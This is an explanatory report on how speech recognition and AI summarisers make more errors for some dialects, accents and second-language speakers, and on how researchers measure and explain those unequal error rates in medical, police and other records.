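# Unequal Error Rates in Speech-Driven AI Systems and Who Bears the Harm

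## How speech becomes a transcript, a summary and a record

Speech recognition software turns recorded speech into text. People have used it for dictation for decades, and until recently the text was the end product. Since large language models became widely available, companies have added one, the summariser, to turn the transcript into a clinical note, a police report, meeting minutes or a score. The people who rely on the result often never see the transcript or hear the recording.

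There is strong evidence that speech recognition makes more mistakes for some speakers than for others, depending on their dialect, accent and language background. The evidence on whether the finished notes and summaries are also worse for those speakers is thinner and mixed.

Researchers have studied medical uses most closely. An AI scribe records a medical visit, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to review, as the legal scholar Sara Gerke explained to the AMA Journal of Ethics (2025). About 30 per cent of US doctors use one, according to a New York Times article that the Oman Observer reprinted as *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026). Some employers run recorded job interviews through speech recognition and have a model score the answers. Draft One, a product of the body-camera company Axon, transcribes the camera's audio and turns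 it into a first-person report for American police officers to edit. Police reports are often the only official account of an incident, according to the ACLU (2024), a civil-liberties organisation. Some courts use similar software to transcribe hearings. Meeting software summarises conversations ranging from sales calls to probation appointments. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley note in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) that Britain's Ministry of Justice regularly publishes how many probation meetings its tool has summarised and roughly how much time that has saved, but no figures on accuracy.

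### One visit, step by step

In an invented visit, a man in his sixties sees his doctor for six minutes about stomach pain, accompanied by his daughter. He points to a place under his ribs and winces when the doctor presses on it. When the doctor asks how the pain has been, he answers, "Um, I have not had the pain since last Monday."

First, the microphone in a phone or tablet converts sound into an electrical signal, which the device measures thousands of times a second and stores as numbers. The recording misses anything silent, such as a pointing finger, a wince, or reasoning the doctor kept to herself. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a clinician's review of how AI scribes work, explains that once the sound is digital, each later stage works from the output of the stage before it and has no access to the visit itself. Police reports written with Draft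 One lose the same kind of information, because the software uses the spoken dialogue and not the video, according to the digital-rights group EFF.

Next, speech recognition software matches patterns in the signal to probable words, relying partly on the sound and partly on which word sequences were common in its training data. More than one wording often fits, particularly when people talk fast, talk over each other or have an accent that was rare in the training data. The transcript usually keeps only one wording and doesn't show how likely the alternatives were. Harrington and her co-authors used a variant of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, to transcribe clear recordings of thirteen young British men, each wearing his own microphone in a quiet room. In 69 places, the researchers could not work out what the speaker had said. The system supplied words for 57 of those places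 (83%) and skipped the other twelve without leaving any mark. The sample was small, but the recording conditions were good, and a reader of the transcripts could not have known where the 69 places were.

Most products also divide the transcript by speaker, which engineers call diarisation, and attach roles such as clinician and patient. This step can misidentify who made a statement even when every word is right. Kuhn gives the example of a clinician's question recorded as something the patient reported. In the invented visit, if the daughter mentions an ulcer she had last year, a wrong label would attribute it to her father. The risk grows with the number of people talking. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) describes consultations of about two minutes in which relatives routinely speak on the patient's behalf, often mixing languages within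 a sentence. Some products omit speaker labels in such settings. According to Microsoft's *Configure your settings*, a help page for its scribe Dragon Copilot, the transcript of a multilingual recording is a single block of text in the language spoken, with no speakers marked, while the note is in English.

The summariser then drafts the note from the transcript and some instructions, such as to use the standard headings of subjective, objective, assessment and plan. It usually does not receive the audio. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude from this that the quality of the transcript effectively determines the quality of the note, which is probably a little too strong, as the man's answer illustrates. Suppose the software dropped one word and the transcript reads "I have had the pain since last Monday". That sentence is grammatical, and a faithful summary of it is "pain since last Monday", the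 opposite of what he said. But if the doctor replied that she was glad it had gone, a capable summariser could use her reply to recover the meaning. Errors in the transcript and errors in the note therefore need to be counted separately.

Drafting also removes material by design. Microsoft says Dragon Copilot's note contains only the medically relevant information in the recording. The note leaves out small talk and, usually, the patient's own wording and hesitations. A human note-taker would omit most of this too, but would have heard the patient speak, whereas the summariser has no audio to check when a line of the transcript looks odd.

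The doctor now reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. She is responsible for what it contains, and NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* asks clinicians to check the notes every time they use such a tool. She was in the room, which is an advantage that no later reader will have, but she may be checking against memory alone. Whether she can check against anything better depends on the product:

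- Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* rules out playback altogether. The nurse who made the recording can read the transcript, but only during the current shift, and nobody else can.
- Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence* describes the opposite arrangement. A clinician highlights a line of the note, sees the passage of transcript behind it and can play the original audio.

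Outside medicine the check may cover less. For the probation tool, Harrington and colleagues report, it may involve only the summary.

The evidence needed to check a transcript is usually lost at the storage stage. NHS England advises that once a professional has signed off the summary, the organisation could delete the recording and the transcript and keep only the summary, unless it needs them longer to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Its suggested wording for patients includes "the recording will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate". Retention periods vary widely among companies and hospitals. SimplePractice, whose software many therapists use, deletes the audio as soon as the transcript exists. The hospital system UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, Microsoft for up to 90 days, and Commure's *Data retention policy* sets a period of six years.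 In *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off, since prompt deletion protects privacy but prevents anyone from verifying the transcript later. They suggest a short, access-controlled retention period before deletion. A hospital that has deleted its audio cannot check whether its scribe made more mistakes for some groups of patients than for others.

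Clinicians and administrators then use the signed note for referral letters, clinical codes, prescriptions, billing, insurance and later treatment decisions. A specialist who sees "pain since last Monday" in a referral letter is reading a sentence that a colleague approved, and has nothing to check it against. Patients can ask to see the note, but in the US they typically cannot get the recording or the transcript. In England, patients have a legal right of access to both for as long as the organisation holds them.

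### Word error rate

To say how good a transcript is, researchers compare it with a reference, a transcript that people have prepared and believe to be correct. A program lines up the two texts using the fewest possible edits and counts three kinds of difference. A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. Word error rate is their total divided by the number of words actually spoken:

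Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference

The man's sentence has ten words, counting "um". Suppose the software gets three things wrong:

| Spoken | um | I | have | not | had | the | pain | since | – | last | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | um | I | have | – | had | the | pain | since | the | last | Sunday |
| Error | | | | deletion | | | | | insertion | | substitution |

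That makes one substitution, one deletion and one insertion, so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 10, or 30%. For a set of recordings, researchers divide the total errors by the total words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors, as *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a paper on dictation software, points out. If a patient says "no" and the transcript reads "no I don't", the rate is 2 ÷ 1, or 200%.

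Suppose the software makes just one mistake. In one transcript it drops "um", and the sentence loses nothing useful to a doctor. In another it drops "not", and the transcript says that a man whose pain has stopped has had pain since last Monday. Both transcripts score 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. Some testers remove fillers such as "um" before scoring, but a lost "the" still counts as much as a lost "not". Under a strict count, even a spelling difference can count as an error. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (2025) gives the example of a transcript that has "um" where the reference has "umm". Insertions count the same way. Harrington and colleagues show that transcribing "I was at home" as "I was home" or "I was not at home" gives the same 25% score, though only the second could change the course of a police investigation.

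Word error rate does not single out consequential errors, the ones that change what a reader would believe or do. In *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026) compared several measures with people's judgements of English transcripts. Word error rate agreed with those judgements least. Counting errors letter by letter did better, as did scores based on similarity of meaning.

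The reference transcript also deserves some suspicion. Transcribers must choose between "gonna" and "going to", and whichever they choose, the other counts as an error. They often start from the machine's own output and correct it, as did Harrington and her co-authors, who also cite experiments in which seeing a transcript changed what listeners thought they heard. A reference made by correction plausibly leans a little towards the machine's output, which would make the machine's error rate look lower than it is.

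Researchers still use word error rate because it is easy to compute and lets them compare systems or groups of speakers. They have no equivalent measure for summaries. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* (Alabbad and Alhoshan, 2026) reviews nineteen studies that combined speech recognition with a language model. The studies mostly judged the recognition step by word error rate, but they shared no standard measure for what the language model wrote. This probably helps explain why the evidence about unequal errors is much better for transcripts than for notes.

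### Dialect, accent and first language

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar, words and sounds. Saying "they was" instead of "they were" is a matter of dialect, while saying "they were" with Bradford vowels is a matter of accent. A person's first language usually affects how they pronounce any language they learn later.

In everyday talk, people tend to use "accent" and "dialect" only for the way others speak. Linguists use both words neutrally, as Wolfram and Schilling (2015) do with "dialect" in their textbook on American English. In this sense the standard variety is a dialect like any other, and everyone has an accent, including newsreaders. In *Everyone has an accent*, a 2023 survey of papers from a leading speech-technology conference, Markl and Lai found researchers describing some speakers as "unaccented" or as having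 "no accent". This generally means that the speaker sounds close to the standard variety. Of the 66 papers on accent variation that they examined, only 12 named the accent in the title.

A test result for "accented speech" is hard to use unless the testers specify whose accent they tested and whose speech they compared it with. Broad groupings can also hide a lot of variation. Second-language speakers who share a first language still differ widely in how they talk, depending partly on where and when they learned the second. The thirteen men in Harrington's recordings were all born in Britain, but they differed by city (Bradford or Leicester) and by language background (Anglo or Punjabi). Dividing them into native and non-native speakers of English would reveal very little about how they sound.

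NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* cautions that the technology may work less consistently for some accents and regional dialects, for people who speak English as a second language and for people with speech impairments. It advises organisations to confirm that a product works for patients with different accents. The guidance leaves three questions open. The first is which speakers' words the software gets wrong more often, and by how much, for example whether it would miss a "not" more often when a patient says it than when a doctor does. The second is whether these errors carry over into the summary, or whether the summariser corrects, omits or compounds them. The third is where to focus human checking, since nobody has time to replay every recording and the errors may be concentrated among particular speakers.

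## Measuring error rates by dialect, accent and first language

To find out whose words speech recognition gets wrong most often, researchers record people from different groups, run the recordings through the same software and compare the word error rates. The choice of speakers, the topics they discuss and the quality of the microphone can create a difference in error rates that has nothing to do with dialect, or hide one that does.

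### Unequal error rates

A speaker's error rate is the word error rate over everything she said, and a group's error rate is the average of its speakers' rates. A system has unequal error rates for two groups if these averages would differ across everyone in the groups. A test records only a few dozen people, so it can only estimate that difference.

A group's error rate depends on whether it is calculated across all words or averaged across speakers. For example, a group might have three speakers. Two of them say 100 words each, and the software gets 10 words wrong for each. The third says 800 words, and the software gets 240 wrong. Pooling all the words gives 260 errors in 1,000 words, or 26%. Averaging the three speakers' rates (10%, 10% and 30%) gives about 17%. The pooled figure mostly reflects the third speaker, who said 80% of the words. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible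 Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, recommend averaging by speaker and point out that some published audits don't.

*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, sets out seven formal definitions of fairness for speech. Most audits of speech recognition use the simplest, statistical parity, under which two groups should have the same error rate. Conditional statistical parity compares only speakers who are alike in other respects, such as age, background noise and the words they said. Statistical parity covers the errors people experience whatever the cause, so it counts the errors in a patient's transcript even if they come from his old phone. Conditional statistical parity is more useful for working out why error rates differ between groups.

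### Gap and ratio

Suppose a company updates its speech recognition software, and researchers test both versions on the same two groups of speakers:

| Version | Group A | Group B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| New | 9% | 3% | 6 points | 3 |

The gap (one error rate minus the other) has shrunk, but the ratio (one rate divided by the other) has doubled, so group A's error rate is now three times group B's instead of one and a half times. The company could say that the disparity has narrowed and a critic could say that it has widened, and both would be correct.

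The gap measures how many more errors group A's speakers face. In a visit where the patient says 1,000 words, group A's transcripts used to contain 100 more errors than group B's, and now they contain 60 more. The ratio measures how the remaining errors divide between the groups. If both groups speak the same number of words, group A's share of all errors has risen from 60% to 75%, which matters to a manager deciding whose transcripts to check. The update cut group B's errors by 85% and group A's by 70%. Neither the gap nor the ratio shows that both groups' error rates fell, so an audit should always report both rates.

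Ratios are unstable when error rates are low. Error rates of 1.5% and 0.5% also give a ratio of 3, but the gap is only one percentage point. Ratios also depend on whether researchers count errors or correct words. In the update that doubled the ratio of errors, group A's share of correct words rose from 70% to 91% and group B's from 80% to 97%, so the ratio of accuracies moved closer to 1. The gap in percentage points is the same whether researchers count errors or correct words.

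Readers should also check how a paper defines "gap". Herron and colleagues describe a common measure, often labelled "WER gap", that expresses each group's error rate as a percentage above or below the average and then subtracts the lowest figure from the highest. Despite its name, this measure behaves like a ratio. If groups A and B are the same size, the old version scores 40 (20% above average and 20% below) and the new one scores 100.

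### What can fake a gap or hide one

If speakers with one accent describe their medication while speakers with another describe their weekend, the first group will probably have more errors even if accent makes no difference, because drug names are hard for the software. Researchers can check for this by measuring perplexity, a measure of how predictable each group's sentences are to a language model. Whether they should correct for differences in perplexity depends on what they want to know. If speakers of a dialect use words and grammar that the software handles badly, correcting for that difference hides part of the problem.

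Recording quality can also differ between groups. Herron and colleagues give the example of speakers of low socioeconomic status, who are more likely to record with background noise or poor equipment. Using the same equipment for everyone doesn't always solve this, since phone-line compression degrades women's voices more than men's, according to research that Lin and colleagues cite. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) raised the issue for the Corpus of Regional African American Language, the most widely used collection of African American speech. They call it confounding by provenance, meaning that both the source of a recording and the way the speaker talks can affect the error rate.

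Small samples are probably the most common weakness. People differ a lot in how well software recognises them, even within a group, so a handful of speakers can make a group look better or worse than it is. Herron and colleagues give a standard formula for the number of speakers needed in each group:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ ÷ δ)²

Here σ is the typical spread of error rates between speakers in the same group, and δ is the gap the researchers want to detect. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. With a spread of 15 points and a gap of 10, the formula gives about 35 speakers per group. Detecting a 5-point gap takes four times as many, about 140. Extra recordings of the same speakers help only up to a point, because the differences between speakers remain.

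Groups also overlap. Herron and colleagues give the example of a test set in which one man in 20 but only one woman in 100 has Parkinson's disease, which makes speech harder to recognise. A researcher who didn't know this might conclude that the software works worse for men. Results from real audits also conflict on gender. *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System* (2026) describes an earlier audit of YouTube's English captions that found more errors for women, while other audits have found more for men.

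Separate averages by gender and by dialect can also hide high error rates for a particular combination of the two. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) summarises work by Harris and colleagues, who compared Standard American English, African American English, Chicano English and Spanglish and found the worst results for women who spoke the minority dialects. Broad labels can hide differences as well. In *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026), the "Latino" and "Asian" accent groups had the highest error rates in a set of voice recordings. But Herron and colleagues warn that the "Asian" category in a dataset from the speaker company Sonos mixes people from South Asia and East Asia, so its average may not describe either group.

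### Same scripts and speaker terms

The simplest way to control for differences in topic is to have everyone say the same thing. Contributors to the Speech Accent Archive, a public collection of recordings from around the world, read aloud one short paragraph that begins "Please call Stella". Any difference in error rates must then come from the voice or the recording, not the choice of words.

People reading a script don't use their own grammar and vocabulary, and they tend to speak carefully, so same-script tests probably understate the gap in conversation. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found that even some of the newest systems had a gap of about 10 points between American and minority accents on simple scripted sentences, and about 20 points on unscripted speech.

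Researchers who cannot control what people say can use regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of several factors at once. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, proposed a version that has a separate term for each speaker. For each utterance, it takes this form:

log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + group effect + speaker effect + effects of other factors

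Because the model uses logarithms, the effects multiply. A group effect of 0.4 corresponds to about 1.5 times as many errors per word, so the method estimates the ratio between error rates rather than the difference. Each person also has a speaker effect, assumed to come from a bell curve centred on zero. If the software makes many errors on one man's speech, his speaker effect can account for them instead of the effect for everybody who shares his accent. The other factors might include age, gender or noise. Liu and colleagues also suggest adding a numerical summary of what each sentence says. If a group effect remains after that, pronunciation is a more likely cause than wording.

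They simulated tests in which the two groups had the same underlying error rate and counted how often each method found a difference. A sound method should do so about 5% of the time. In one simulation, an outside factor, such as noise, raised errors by 11% and was present in 90% of one group's utterances but 10% of the other's. Simply comparing error rates gave a false alarm 83.3% of the time and the regression 5.1%. In another simulation, there was no outside factor, but each group had only 100 speakers, who differed a good deal from one another. The simple comparison gave a false alarm 42.6% of the time and the regression 5.2%.

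They then tried both methods on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings. The simple comparison showed significantly fewer errors for men than for women on one part of the test set, with 40 speakers, and significantly more on the other, with 33. The regression gave similar ratios but with much wider uncertainty, and neither difference was significant. The contradictory findings seem to have come from which speakers happened to be in each part.

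Regression can correct only for recorded variables. If the dataset doesn't show who had a cold or a cheap microphone, the model can account for those effects only as part of the differences between speakers.

### The Fair-speech case study

Herron and colleagues showed how much these choices matter by re-analysing Fair-speech, a dataset built for this kind of audit. It contains 56 hours of voice commands from 593 paid speakers, who reported their own gender, age, ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic background. The researchers tested Whisper-medium and two versions of Wav2vec, an open model from Meta, and excluded noisy recordings and extreme outliers.

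They first compared the groups as they stood. Men had about twice the error rate of women, a much larger gap than other studies find. People aged 31 to 45 had higher error rates than both younger and older adults, although voices barely change in middle age. Native English speakers had slightly higher error rates than average, while several groups of non-native speakers had lower ones. Taken at face value, these results would suggest that a clinic should worry about middle-aged men who are native English speakers.

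Next, the researchers compared only groups that matched on every recorded trait except one, such as men and women of the same age, ethnicity, first language and background. The age and gender differences disappeared, but the difference between Black and white speakers remained. Across the combinations of other traits, error rates were higher for Black speakers than for comparable speakers, and lower for white speakers.

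Ethnicity also explained the odd result for native English speakers. When Herron and colleagues split this group by ethnicity, only the Black speakers did worse than everyone else, and they did so on all three systems. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), a test of nine open models, found that a larger version of Whisper had an error rate of 8.2% for native English speakers in Fair-speech and 3.8% for native Mandarin speakers. This was again because the native English group included so many Black and Native American speakers.

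The case study is convincing on the Black–white difference, partly because the result held for three systems with different training data. It is less useful for first languages, because most had too few speakers to support any conclusion, including that the software works equally well for them. Among groups defined by a combination of traits, Whisper performed worst for a Native Hawaiian group, but the researchers caution that findings about such narrow groups are more likely to be false. Their decision to remove outliers is also debatable. Some speakers had average error rates above 100%, which may well reflect faulty recordings, but these may also be the people the software serves worst.

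### Three audits of American English

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), an audit by Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, brought wide attention to the problem. They tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found an average error rate of about 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

To limit confounding, the researchers selected recordings so that the Black and white speakers had similar distributions of age and gender, and they measured how predictable the sentences were and how many features of African American English each speaker used. Herron and colleagues criticise the matching because balancing age and gender separately doesn't guarantee the same proportion of, say, young women in each group. They also note that, although the headline figures don't show it, Black speakers from Rochester, New York, had error rates comparable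 to those of white speakers, so race alone did not predict how well the software would do.

All five companies have had years to change their software since then, so the exact figures are now out of date. Later studies have mostly found differences in the same direction, but of varying size.

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, compared four groups of native English speakers from the Pacific Northwest. Each of the 16 speakers, four per group, read words in the frame "write ___ today", so that everyone said the same things. The researchers tested the systems in 2022, with these error rates:

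| Speakers | Apple | Amazon | Google | IBM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 24% | 9% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Caucasian American | 14% | 7% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| ChicanX | 24% | 13% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Yakama | 24% | 12% | 23% | 23% | 21% |

ChicanX speakers are Mexican American, and the Yakama are a Native American people of Washington State. The differences in the table are less consistent across systems than the researchers describe. IBM's software had the same error rate for African American and white speakers, and a much higher one for ChicanX speakers. Whether Amazon or IBM shows the larger disparity between ChicanX and white speakers again depends on the measure. IBM has the larger gap (14 points, compared with Amazon's 6), but Amazon has the higher ratio (1.9, compared with IBM's 1.7).

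Scott and colleagues report that the group differences were highly significant in a regression with a term for each speaker, but each group had only four speakers. If speakers varied as much as Herron and colleagues assume, a test of this size could reliably detect only gaps of about 30 points or more. Speakers probably vary less when reading a word list, but the figures are still better treated as an indication than as an estimate for whole communities.

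The study also tracked eleven pronunciation features that vary between American dialects. For example, some people pronounce "cot" and "caught" differently while others pronounce them alike, and some pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike. Trained linguists had already transcribed the sounds each person made. The researchers compared those sounds with the dictionary pronunciation of each word the software wrote, then looked for errors that coincided with one of the features. In several cases the software wrote "cot" when an African American or ChicanX speaker said "caught". On Google's system, pronouncing the two words differently coincided with five errors for African American speakers and one for white speakers.

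Scott and colleagues conclude that differences in vowels drive the disparity, particularly for African American speakers, but their counts cannot support a claim that strong. Their tally by system covers three features, which together coincided with at most 13 errors for any group on any system, out of totals that ranged from 593 to 3,889. White speakers pronounced "cot" and "caught" differently almost as often as African American speakers did, and Yakama speakers never did, yet the error rate for Yakama speakers was well above that for white speakers. The study's design is better evidence that pronunciation plays a role, because everyone read the same words, so differences in vocabulary and grammar cannot explain the gaps.

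Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, tested the software on recordings of patients talking with visiting nurses in New York, the kind of speech an AI scribe has to handle. Thirty-five Black and white patients took part, but the error rates come from only ten of them, five Black and five white, whose recordings were long and had little background noise. People who knew both groups' dialects transcribed 860 utterances, because the commercial transcription services the researchers checked got 14% of the words wrong.

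Amazon's general-purpose system had a median error rate of 50% for the Black patients' utterances and 33% for the white patients'. For Amazon's medical system, the figures were 54% and 37%. Whisper's were 75% and 72%, a difference that could be due to chance, but the smaller gap was little advantage because its error rates were so high for both groups. The statistical tests appear to count each utterance as separate evidence, a mistake Liu and colleagues warn about, and five people per group cannot represent all Black or white patients. Utterance length probably doesn't explain the gaps, because although the software made far more errors on short utterances, both groups averaged about 13 words per utterance.

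Amazon's general system had an average error rate of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words, against 37% on those of more than eleven, partly because it attached correct words to the wrong speaker. A patient's brief "no" is therefore at particular risk of error. In a software count of words by category, the general system's transcripts had too few negations, mainly for Black patients, while the medical system's transcripts tended to have too many. With so few patients, this is only a hint that the software may lose "not" more often for some people.

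Error rates for drug names and other medical terms, however, were higher for white patients than for Black patients, though the whole sample contained only 21 such words. A gap in word error rate doesn't necessarily mean an equal gap in consequential errors. The study also examined only transcripts, so it cannot show whether a finished note would have been worse for the Black patients.

### Speakers of English as a second language

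Metzger and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison. They tested 16 systems, released between 2021 and 2025 by developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who had learned English as a second language. None of the developers had used these recordings in their published tests. For each set, the researchers compared a standard accent (mainstream American or southern British) with the accent that had the highest average error rate.

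The average gap over the 16 systems ranged from 9 points (Irish versus southern British English) to 26 points (Vietnamese-accented versus American English). These gaps are for the worst-served accent in each set, and a typical second-language speaker would have a smaller one.

The researchers tested whether the gap shrinks as developers train bigger systems on more data, as many people expect, and found a statistically significant decline in only two of the eight sets. In one, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, the gap had narrowed overall but widened again in the latest releases, and the newest system's gap was about 9 points, the same as the historical average.

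Progress was also uneven from one release to the next. When a newer system did worse than an older one, its error rate rose more on average for the minority accent than for the standard accent in every set, though in two sets the difference could have been due to chance. The most extreme case was MMS, a Meta system designed to cover more than 1,000 languages, whose error rate on one minority accent was 65 points higher than that of the system before it. This comparison is not quite fair because MMS had a different purpose from the other systems. NVIDIA's Canary is a better comparison, since it topped a leading public ranking with an error rate of about 5%. Its error rate was higher than those of Whisper versions from several years earlier by about 7 points on English with a Cantonese accent and about 10 points on English with a Nkore accent (Nkore is a Ugandan language).

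Multilingual systems often detect the spoken language before transcribing it, and an error at this step can produce a transcript in the wrong language. Feng, Tan and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition*, report that Whisper and MMS frequently misidentify the language when people speak with varied accents and dialects. Even leading systems often transcribe Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, as Bahasa (Malay or Indonesian) or Tamil. Setting the language manually avoids the need for detection.

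The newest voice systems answer speech without first transcribing it, and they also seem to have accent gaps. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of spoken comprehension questions correctly when the voice had a General American accent and 88.1% when it had a Mandarin accent. That 5.7-point gap is about a third of the gap in the 2020 audit, but the ratio of error rates, 1.9, is about the same. The two results are only loosely comparable because the newer test measured answers and not transcripts, but they show that errors can become much rarer for everyone while the ratio between groups barely changes.

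Part of the measured gap in error rates between second-language and native speakers may be harmless. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites research that found learners use fillers such as "um" more than twice as often as native speakers, and in another study Whisper transcribed only 56% of disfluent words correctly. If testers count missing fillers as errors, learners' error rates will overstate the problems a reader of the transcript would notice. Few studies of learners' speech report how accurately systems transcribe names and other key words, which matter more.

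### Dialects of other languages

The evidence is patchier outside English, and some of the largest differences are hard to interpret. *Beyond Word Error Rate*, by researchers at a dictation company, includes tests of eleven current systems on other languages in October and November 2026. Most had error rates below 10% on Mandarin and the European languages, but all eleven had rates between 48.8% and 61.8% on Emirati Arabic. Of 220 non-English clips, 21 were hard for all eleven systems, and 20 of those were in Emirati or Saudi Arabic. Specifying the regional variety, in systems that allowed it, made almost no difference.

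The Arabic results probably reflect a real problem, since it appeared in every product tested, but its size is less certain. Each dialect had only 20 clips, and these came from different collections than the Modern Standard Arabic clips, so recording conditions and topics also differed. Arabic dialects also have no standard spelling, so some of the errors may only be spelling differences.

The error rate can combine different kinds of failure, and Urdu is a good example. Urdu and Hindi are close when spoken but are written in different scripts. Three of the eleven systems transcribed most of the Urdu clips in the Hindi script and failed on 85% to 95% of them, while the best system had an error rate of 12.3%. The systems that used the wrong script may have recognised many of the words correctly. A clinician who reads only Urdu script still couldn't use the transcript, but a summariser that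 can process both scripts might be able to.

The gap in error rates between dialects can depend on speakers' age. A group led by Siyuan Feng compared Dutch speakers from the Netherlands and from Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Herron and colleagues report that the gap between the two regions was largest among children and teenagers and smallest among older adults, so a test on adults alone would have underestimated it.

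### What average scores conceal

Developers usually advertise their software with an average error rate on standard test sets. This average mostly reflects how well the software works for the speakers who supplied most of the recordings. In VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches from the European Parliament, 29 of about 1,800 transcribed hours are accented English. If a system's error rate on those 29 hours rose from 10% to 60%, its average over the whole collection would rise by less than one percentage point.

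Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English recordings in the technical reports for the systems they tested. Only 12 considered accent, and the reports for three systems included none that did. Mainstream American English was always included, often in several settings, such as phone calls, lectures and audiobooks. The researchers argue that new releases rarely get worse for American speakers because developers would notice in these tests. A decline for speakers with a Vietnamese accent may go unnoticed. In *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, a review of 44 papers, Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about tests built around standard American English.

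Two systems with the same average can also fail in different circumstances. In the dictation tests, Zoom's system and one of OpenAI's had error rates of 7.4% and 7.3% on ordinary English read in a quiet room. When the same speaker whispered, the rates were 34.7% and 8.8%, mostly because Zoom's system left words out. That comparison rests on one person's voice, but in a separate test with 107 speakers, Zoom's error rate rose from 0.9% to 25.0% for whispered speech. A patient too weak to speak up could be much worse off with one product than with the other, and an ordinary test would not reveal it. Similarly, Mei, Choi and colleagues argue in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* that standard audits can miss serious failures for people with aphasia, a language disorder.

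Word error rate can conceal differences between groups. In a different paper also called *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) found that measures based on meaning exposed biases that word error rate missed.

Herron and colleagues note that many of the most prominent test sets, including LibriSpeech, include too little information about their speakers for anyone to calculate error rates by group. A buyer cannot always fill this gap later. A hospital that wants error rates for its own patients would need recordings it has not yet deleted, accurate reference transcripts, and some record of how its patients speak.

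## Why recognition errors concentrate among some speakers

Most current speech recognisers consist mainly of an encoder, which turns sound into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into text. Developers train both on very large collections of recordings. Errors can concentrate among a group of speakers for at least four reasons. The recordings may include little of the group's speech. The system may match their pronunciation of a word to a different word. It may lose fine detail when it compresses the sound before decoding. When the sound is unclear, the decoder may write whatever text is generally likely.

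These causes overlap. A system probably misrecognizes an Appalachian vowel partly because its training recordings include few Appalachian speakers. Researchers can separate the causes only by varying one while holding the others constant. So far they have done this reasonably well for training data and invented text, less well for pronunciation, and hardly at all for compression.

### Too little training speech

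Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied recordings from Amazon's voice assistant in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*. They had no demographic information about individual customers, so they used census data to find 431 US ZIP codes where one demographic group made up at least 75% of residents and the software performed poorly. Recordings from those ZIP codes made up 0.8% of the training data, and speakers there had an error rate 56.3% higher than speakers elsewhere.

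The researchers then raised the group's share of the data to 9% by adding recordings that a stronger model had transcribed. The relative difference fell from 56.3% to 46.2%, though about two points of that fall came from a slight rise in the error rate of speakers elsewhere. The elevenfold increase in share removed less than a fifth of the difference. This is good evidence that scarcity of data contributes to the difference but doesn't fully explain it.

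Another remedy worked better and needed no new recordings. The researchers gave the model an extra input that marked whether the speaker came from one of the 431 ZIP codes, and the difference fell to 38.5%. Perhaps the original model had to match sounds to words the same way for everybody, and the label let it use two ways. However, a hospital might reasonably hesitate to label patients by neighbourhood.

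The transcripts that developers train on may also be worse for some groups. Amazon had three people transcribe each recording independently. All three disagreed on 26.2% of recordings from the badly served ZIP codes and on 16.9% of the others. If the transcribers didn't know the dialect well, adding more recordings would also have added more transcription mistakes. Errors in the reference transcripts may also account for some of the measured gap.

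Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023) studied Google's short voice queries in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification*. Only 5% of the original training data came from southern states, and their classifier for African American English flagged 2% of that. They used the classifier and rough location to pick 8.5 million likely African American English queries from a huge untranscribed store, transcribed them with a stronger model, and trained the recogniser further on them. Its error rate on African American English fell from 6.5% to 6.0%, while its rate on mainstream American English stayed at 5.2%, so the gap shrank from 1.3 points to 0.8.

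The choice of recordings mattered more than the quantity. Fine-tuning on 3 million southern queries lowered the African American English error rate to 6.1%, while 5.5 million queries from big cities lowered it only to 6.3%. The researchers chose their test recordings with the same classifier, so the gains could be smaller for speakers the classifier misses.

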